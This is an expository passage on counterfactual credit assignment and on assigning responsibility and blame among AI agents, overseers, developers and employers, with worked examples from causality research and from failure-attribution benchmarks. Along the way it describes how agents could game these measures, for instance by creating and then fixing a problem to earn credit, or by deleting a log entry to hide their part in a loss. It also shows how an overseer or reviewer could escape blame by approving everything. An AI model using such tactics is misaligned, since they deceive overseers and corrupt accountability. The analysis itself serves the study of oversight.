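An agent can disrupt the matching of random numbers by writing more or fewer lines, but this only adds noise. Surio, Engel and colleagues prove that the average credit is correct however well the runs match, so the agent gains nothing. When they used one seed for the whole episode, a change in the length of one turn shifted all the later random numbers, and the correlation fell to 0.29. Both ways of assigning the numbers sample from the same policy, but they can produce different counterfactual outcomes for a particular episode. A developer who uses a twin to explain a single failure should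 therefore report how the twin shared its random numbers.

### Dividing credit among actions that need each other

Replacing one action at a time can assign too much credit. If an agent earns 1 point by picking up a key and unlocking a door, replacing either action loses the whole point, so each seems to deserve full credit. Li, Lee and Bareinboim instead use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. They replace groups of actions with samples from a comparison policy and average the difference each action makes over all possible replacement orders. Picking up the key and unlocking the door then get half a point each. The credits always add up to the actual return minus the return with every action replaced.

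When an imagined run reaches the same state and takes the same action as the actual run at the same step, the method reuses what actually happened. Otherwise it draws new random numbers. Li, Lee and Bareinboim acknowledge that this assumption only selects one of the causal models that fit the environment and doesn't restrict the environment itself. Surio, Engel and colleagues instead keep the same random numbers even after the two runs have diverged.

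The tests used small artificial environments. In one with 100 steps, the first action determined whether the last action or a coin toss decided the reward. With substantial noise in the rewards, the Shapley method outperformed all ten other methods, including COCOA and both kinds of hindsight method from the previous decade's work on credit. Without noise, several of the others did as well or better. In another environment, an agent had to resist a shortcut at every step, and only the Shapley method, combined with a way of replaying important runs, still worked beyond 10 steps. It needed 16 imagined runs for each real one, so it used fewer episodes but no less simulation in total.

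The comparison policy strongly affects the credits. In a small maze with a key and a locked door, credit was spread almost evenly over all 13 steps when the comparison policy was random. When the comparison policy walked straight towards the goal, the steps after the door got no credit, because that policy would have taken them anyway. An agent's operator who could choose the comparison policy afterwards could move credit to whichever steps looked best.

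### When credit becomes a payment

During training, the Shapley method compares the agent with its own current policy, as COMA and C3 do. These credits average zero under any policy, so the agent cannot raise their average total by changing its policy. Training still works because the algorithm treats each credit as a fixed number when it computes the update, so the update moves the policy toward higher return.

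A developer who adds up credits to choose between agents, or to pay their operators, creates a different incentive. Suppose an agent locks a shared file at step 1 and unlocks it at step 2. If the file stayed locked, the team would lose 10. In fact it loses nothing, just as if the agent had never touched the file. The developer compares each action with doing nothing:

| Action | Replacing one action at a time | Shapley value |
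|---|---|---|
| Lock the file | 0 | −5 |
| Unlock the file | +10 | +5 |
| Total | +10 | 0 |

Replacing only the first action doesn't change the outcome, because the file is never locked, but replacing only the second leaves the file locked. An agent rewarded by the total of these comparisons therefore gains 10 by creating a problem and solving it. Policy-gradient training wouldn't reinforce locking the file, since locking earns no credit, but a developer who selected agents by their totals would favour the ones that locked it.

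The Shapley total is zero because it compares the whole run with a run in which the agent does nothing from the start. This protection works only if the developer counts the negative credits. If the developer rewards positive credits and ignores negative ones, the agent earns 5 by locking and unlocking the file.

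## Holding AI agents and their overseers responsible for harm

After an accident, an investigator wants to know whose actions caused the harm and how responsible each party is for it, including the people who built the agent or approved its actions.

### When the harm would have happened anyway

Lawyers start with the but-for test, under which an action caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the action. If overriding the clean-up would have saved 10 records, the clean-up caused their loss.

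The but-for test fails when something else would have done the same damage. In the example of Suzy and Billy, his rock would have broken the bottle a moment later if she hadn't thrown hers, so by this test her throw didn't cause the breakage. Philosophers call this pre-emption. The clean-up agent creates the same situation on purpose when it schedules a second deletion in advance.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by letting the investigator hold some of the actual facts fixed. In the latest version of their definition, which Halpern and Pass explain, A caused B if:

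1. A and B both happened.
2. There are some other facts about what happened such that, if those facts had stayed the same and A had been different, B would not have happened.
3. No smaller part of A would have been enough to meet condition 2.

To apply this to the rocks, let ST and BT be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH be 1 if their rocks hit the intact bottle, and BS be 1 if the bottle shatters:

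SH := ST

BH := BT × (1 − SH)

BS := 1 if SH or BH is 1, otherwise 0

Billy's rock hit nothing, so BH = 0. If the investigator holds BH at 0 and sets ST to 0, so that Suzy doesn't throw, no rock hits the bottle and it doesn't shatter (BS = 0). Suzy's throw is therefore a cause. If the investigator instead sets BT to 0, so that Billy doesn't throw, Suzy's rock still hits and the bottle still shatters. The investigator can't hold SH at 0, because it was actually 1, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

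The two interventions in the test on Suzy's throw together describe a strange event in which Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and misses. This scenario is meant to isolate the route by which Suzy's throw broke the bottle, not to predict what would have happened without her.

Under the definition, the clean-up also counts as a cause of the loss of the 10 records, despite the scheduled deletion. The scheduled job found nothing left to delete, so the investigator can hold that fact fixed and suppose that the clean-up never ran, in which case the records survive. The verdict would be the same if the scheduled job belonged to somebody else and would have deleted the records anyway. That verdict suits an investigator who asks who destroyed the records, but not a designer who asks how much worse off the server is.

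The verdict also depends on which variables the model includes. Without SH and BH, neither throw is a cause by itself, and only the two together are a cause. An agent could therefore hide its part in a loss by deleting the log entry that shows which job removed the records.

Halpern and Pass also criticize the original definition for accepting any alternative action, however unlikely. Suppose Bob runs away from a bomb that a 100-digit code would defuse. Because entering the right code would have prevented the explosion, the definition counts his running away as a cause, even if he had no idea what the code was. Halpern and Pass think it more reasonable to ask which code Bob would have entered had he stayed. The same question arises when an overseer could have prevented harm only by spotting one bad line among thousands.

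### Degrees of responsibility and blame

If a candidate wins an election 11–0, every voter for the winner helped cause the result, but each seems less responsible than in a 6–5 win. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure this by counting changes. Let k be the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the action. Then

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

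and the degree is 0 if the action was not a cause. In the 6–5 vote, any one of the six could have changed the result, so k = 0 and each has a degree of 1. In the 11–0 vote, five others would first have to switch sides, so each voter's degree is 1/6. The degrees don't have to add up to 1.

Chockler and Halpern use an earlier version of the definition of a cause, which lets the investigator suppose things that did not happen. Suzy's degree of responsibility can still be either 1 or 1/2. It is 1 if the investigator may suppose that Billy throws and misses, which requires no change because he in fact hit nothing. It is 1/2 if the investigator rules that out as unreasonable and must instead suppose that Billy doesn't throw, which is one change.

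Suppose an operator replaces one agent with 11 copies that decide by majority vote, and all of them vote to delete a database. Each copy's degree of responsibility is 1/6, whereas the single agent's was 1. The operator has diluted responsibility without making the system safer. An investigator can prevent this by intervening on the code that the copies share, because changing it changes all 11 votes.

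Blame depends on what the agent believed before acting. Chockler and Halpern define it as the agent's average degree of responsibility across the situations it thought possible, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one was. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and only one rifle holds live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

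Someone judged on their actual beliefs has a reason not to find things out. By that standard, a doctor who didn't know that a drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure is not to blame for a death it causes. Chockler and Halpern note that a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known, and could base the blame on the beliefs the doctor ought to have had. This removes the reason to stay ignorant, but a court then has to decide what a careful person would have learned. Neither standard takes account of intentions, so neither settles moral responsibility.

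### Agents that respond to one another

Unlike voters, who each act once and at the same time, AI agents act in long sequences and adjust to what others have done, which makes causes harder to identify. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies this in a standard model of several agents that each see only part of their world.

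In one of their examples, an assassin has two chances to poison someone's water, and always does so unless it is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, does nothing at the second, and the victim dies. Overriding the first action alone doesn't save the victim, because the assassin would then use the second chance. Under the but-for test, the cause is therefore a pair of actions, poisoning the water the first time and *not* poisoning it the second time.

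In another example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the water, and an assassin sees this and poisons the wine. Halpern and Pearl's definition counts the bodyguard's action as a cause of death, since the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the poison had stayed there. But if the bodyguard had protected the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

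Triantafyllou and colleagues propose two requirements:

- An action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when taking it in the imagined run. The assassin's inaction at the second chance fails, because it depended on the water's already being poisoned.
- The cause and the facts held fixed must together contain nothing unnecessary. The bodyguard's action fails, because changing where the assassin put the poison is enough to save the victim.

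They tested the definitions on a card game in which two agents play as a team, using 250 games that the team didn't win. In half of the games where the agents took 12 actions in all, Halpern and Pearl's definition broke the rule about information for at least two actions, and the but-for test broke it for at least three. Correcting these errors changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, with the largest total change ranging from 50% to 112% depending on the method. The calculations assumed that the investigator knew every agent's policy and every random input, which is realistic for a computer card game but rarely for an accident.

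The assassin case also shows how an agent can manipulate its degree of responsibility. An assassin who would never have tried again has a degree of 1, but one who would have used the second chance has a degree of only 1/2, because two actions have to change before the victim survives. The more determined killer is therefore rated less responsible. Triantafyllou and colleagues remove this advantage by not counting changes to the agent's own later actions, which gives both assassins a degree of 1.

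### Blame that adds up and blame that rewards good work

Instead of explaining one event, an investigator may want to divide up a team's overall shortfall, the gap between its average result and the best it could have achieved. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove that no method has all four of these properties:

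- Efficiency: the blame adds up to the whole shortfall.
- Symmetry: agents that contribute equally to the shortfall get equal blame.
- Invariance: an agent that contributes nothing gets none.
- Performance monotonicity: if an agent changes its policy in a way that doesn't worsen the team's result, and the others don't change theirs, its blame doesn't rise.

Only performance monotonicity concerns incentives. The others make the division complete and fair.

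A case with one overseer and one agent shows the conflict. Suppose the overseer can either check everything the agent does, which is slow, or approve it all without checking. If the agent is faulty, the result is worth 6 with checks and 5 without. If the agent is flawless, it is worth 6 with checks and 10 without. The agent is faulty, so checking is the better choice. The result falls short of the best possible result, 10, by 4 if the overseer checks and by 5 if not.

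| Method | Overseer's blame if it checks | Overseer's blame if it approves | Total blame if it checks | Total blame if it approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Average participation | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 3.7 |

The Shapley value, which training methods also use to divide credit, assigns the overseer more blame for checking, because that blame depends partly on how well the overseer's choice would have worked with a flawless agent. An overseer that wants to avoid blame would therefore approve everything, which makes the result worse. Marginal contribution measures only how much each party could have improved the result by itself. It gives the overseer the right incentive, but it assigns no blame in one case and more blame in total than the shortfall in the other. Average participation, Triantafyllou and colleagues' own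 method, takes the gain each possible group could have achieved and divides it equally among the group's relevant members. The total blame never exceeds the shortfall, but the method guarantees only a weaker form of performance monotonicity.

They found the same problem in a gridworld where one agent moved a piece and another could override its moves for a penalty. The overriding agent chose its policy using a model of its partner. Marginal contribution and average participation, but not the Shapley value, gave it the least blame when that model was accurate.

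An investigator often has to estimate how the agents behave. For such cases, the researchers add a rule, named after the jurist William Blackstone, that uncertainty should never increase an agent's blame. In their tests, using the best estimate usually led to too much blame for an agent. Following the rule protects the innocent but assigns less blame overall, so an operator has some reason to keep its agent's behaviour hard to estimate.

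Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the Shapley approach to outcomes that depend on chance. Two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow, neither brakes, and they crash. Had they braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The method compares what each car did with what would have happened if it had done its best to avoid a crash:

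| Cars that don't brake | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only the first | 0.6 |
| Only the second | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

The first car's responsibility is the average of 0.6 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.64. The second car's is 0.24. The two add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided. The first car bears more responsibility because it had the better chance of stopping.

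Mu and Najib also calculate how agents would behave if each subtracted a multiple of its responsibility from its reward. How well the brakes work is fixed in their model, but an owner could let them wear out. If the first car's chance of failing to stop rose to 0.6, its responsibility for the same crash would fall from 0.64 to 0.32. An investigator can avoid rewarding this neglect by calculating responsibility as if the car had the brakes it should have had.

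### Which step made the team fail

When a team of language-model agents fails at a task, a developer may have to search a long log for the step to fix. Researchers usually define the decisive step counterfactually, as the one that, if corrected, would have led the rest of the run to succeed. If several steps qualify, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) follows the usual practice of taking the earliest.

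The best-known benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed runs. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), 126 come from automatically generated teams and 58 from a hand-built one, and human experts agreed on the labels. *AgenTracer* (2025) reports how often models found the responsible agent and the decisive step without access to the ground truth:

| Model | Agent, hand-built | Step, hand-built | Agent, automatic | Step, automatic |
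|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.9% | 3.4% | 59.5% | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.4% | 6.9% | 65.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 6.9% | 57.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 60.4% | 13.8% | 36.5% | 32.5% |

These models are now old, and *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that the failed runs came from GPT-4o, which is even older. The scores may also understate what the models could do. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the low scores to the assumption that each failure has one correct explanation.

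A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, builds the counterfactual into its data. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the benchmark was made by inserting one error into each successful run and keeping only the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause, but the inserted errors may not resemble the mistakes agents make on their own.

Models that read the log of a failed run have to guess what would have happened after a correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers should run the alternative, because a reader of the log can't tell a cause from something that accompanied the failure. They had two language models classify 41 papers on failure analysis. One model found one paper in which researchers restored a state in the middle of a run and continued the same agent from there,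 and the other model found three.

Running the alternative can give misleading results if the saved starting state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then restored each state and continued with a fixed script. The restored runs differed from the original in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, so comparing copies would not have revealed the fault. The saved states lacked the current position in the stream of random numbers. Once the researchers saved and restored that position too, every restored run matched the original.

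In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) repeatedly resamples one step from the agent's own policy and lets the run continue. Resampling an early step also resamples every later step, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which resampling still measurably changes the outcome. The method found the right step in small artificial models, but Shah reports no test on real failures.

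Choosing the latest decisive step instead of the earliest can move the blame to a different agent. Suppose one agent writes down a wrong figure and a reviewer, who misses half of all errors, lets it through. Correcting the figure would have saved the task, so the writer took the earliest decisive step. Asking the reviewer again saves half of the runs, so Shah's rule blames the reviewer. But if the reviewer approves everything, asking again never helps and the rule blames the writer, so a reviewer who misses some errors could escape blame by missing all of them.

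### An overseer who approves what a predictable agent proposes

Human overseers can be just as predictable. Suppose the developer's instructions tell an agent to propose deleting old records whenever the disk is nearly full. A human overseer has to approve each deletion, but the employer expects so many approvals an hour that the overseer approves everything. Let T = 1 if the instructions allow deletions and H = 1 if the overseer is too rushed to check. With time to check, the overseer would refuse. The proposal P, the approval V and the loss D are

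P := Q × T

V := P × H

D := 10V

All the variables except D are 1, and 10 records are lost. Nearly any change would have prevented the loss, so the investigator's choice of counterfactual affects who is held responsible for it, but not its size.

| What the investigator supposes | What stays the same | Who looks responsible |
|---|---|---|
| An override stops the proposal | Instructions, workload | The agent |
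| An override stops the approval | Instructions, workload, proposal | The overseer |
| The agent would have proposed nothing, given other instructions | Workload | The developer |
| The overseer would have refused, given more time | Instructions, proposal | The employer |

The first two rows are interventions, and the last two are backtracking counterfactuals. Overriding the agent's proposal doesn't change the overseer's habit of approving everything, but it leaves the overseer with nothing to approve, so the habit looks harmless. An override that made the agent propose a different harmful deletion would expose the habit, because the overseer would approve that too. Overriding the agent's act also benefits the developer, because it leaves the training and instructions behind the act unexamined.

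If the investigator backtracks to different instructions or different training, responsibility moves to the developer. But the overseer can likewise point to the workload, and the employer can point to a customer's deadline. Anyone whose behaviour was predictable can pass responsibility back in this way. If the investigator changes the disk instead, nobody is responsible.

If the records include the proposal and the workload, the statistical-mechanical rule gives no answer for an overseer who always approves. It does give an answer for an overseer who reads half of the proposals, and that overseer may have to bear the loss.

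An investigator can trace the loss to the developer and the employer without backtracking, by treating the instructions and the workload as decisions and overriding each separately. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) connects this kind of test to what people could have done. It proves that a group's actions caused an outcome, in Halpern and Pearl's sense, exactly when the group had a strategy that would have prevented it while everyone else behaved as specified in the model. By that standard, the developer, the employer, the overseer and the agent each caused the loss, because each could have prevented it alone.

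The result depends on which variables count as somebody's actions. In Kerkhove and colleagues' example of a partly automated car, braking is an action of the human driver, but paying attention is part of the environment. A model of the overseer that treated the rush as part of the environment would leave the employer out. The result also depends on the approval procedure. If two overseers approve everything and either approval is enough, neither could have stopped the deletion alone, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If both approvals are necessary, each has a degree of 1. A company that wants its staff to look less responsible would therefore require only one approval, which is less safe.

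In the original case all four parties have a degree of responsibility of 1, so only their degrees of blame can distinguish them. Suppose the overseer thought that one proposal in 100 would destroy records that people needed, while the developer had seen this happen in 30 of 100 tests. The overseer's degree of blame is then 0.01 and the developer's is 0.3. The more predictable an agent is, the more its developer can learn by running it beforehand, and the harder it is for the developer to plead ignorance. If the overseer had the test results and should have read them, the overseer's blame also rises to 0.3, but the developer can't reduce its own blame by sharing them.

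The overseer could still try to escape responsibility by giving up the decision in advance. Suppose the overseer switched on automatic approval a month before the deletion. On the day of the deletion, the overseer did nothing that an investigator could override, so the investigator has to go back a month and override the decision to switch on automatic approval.
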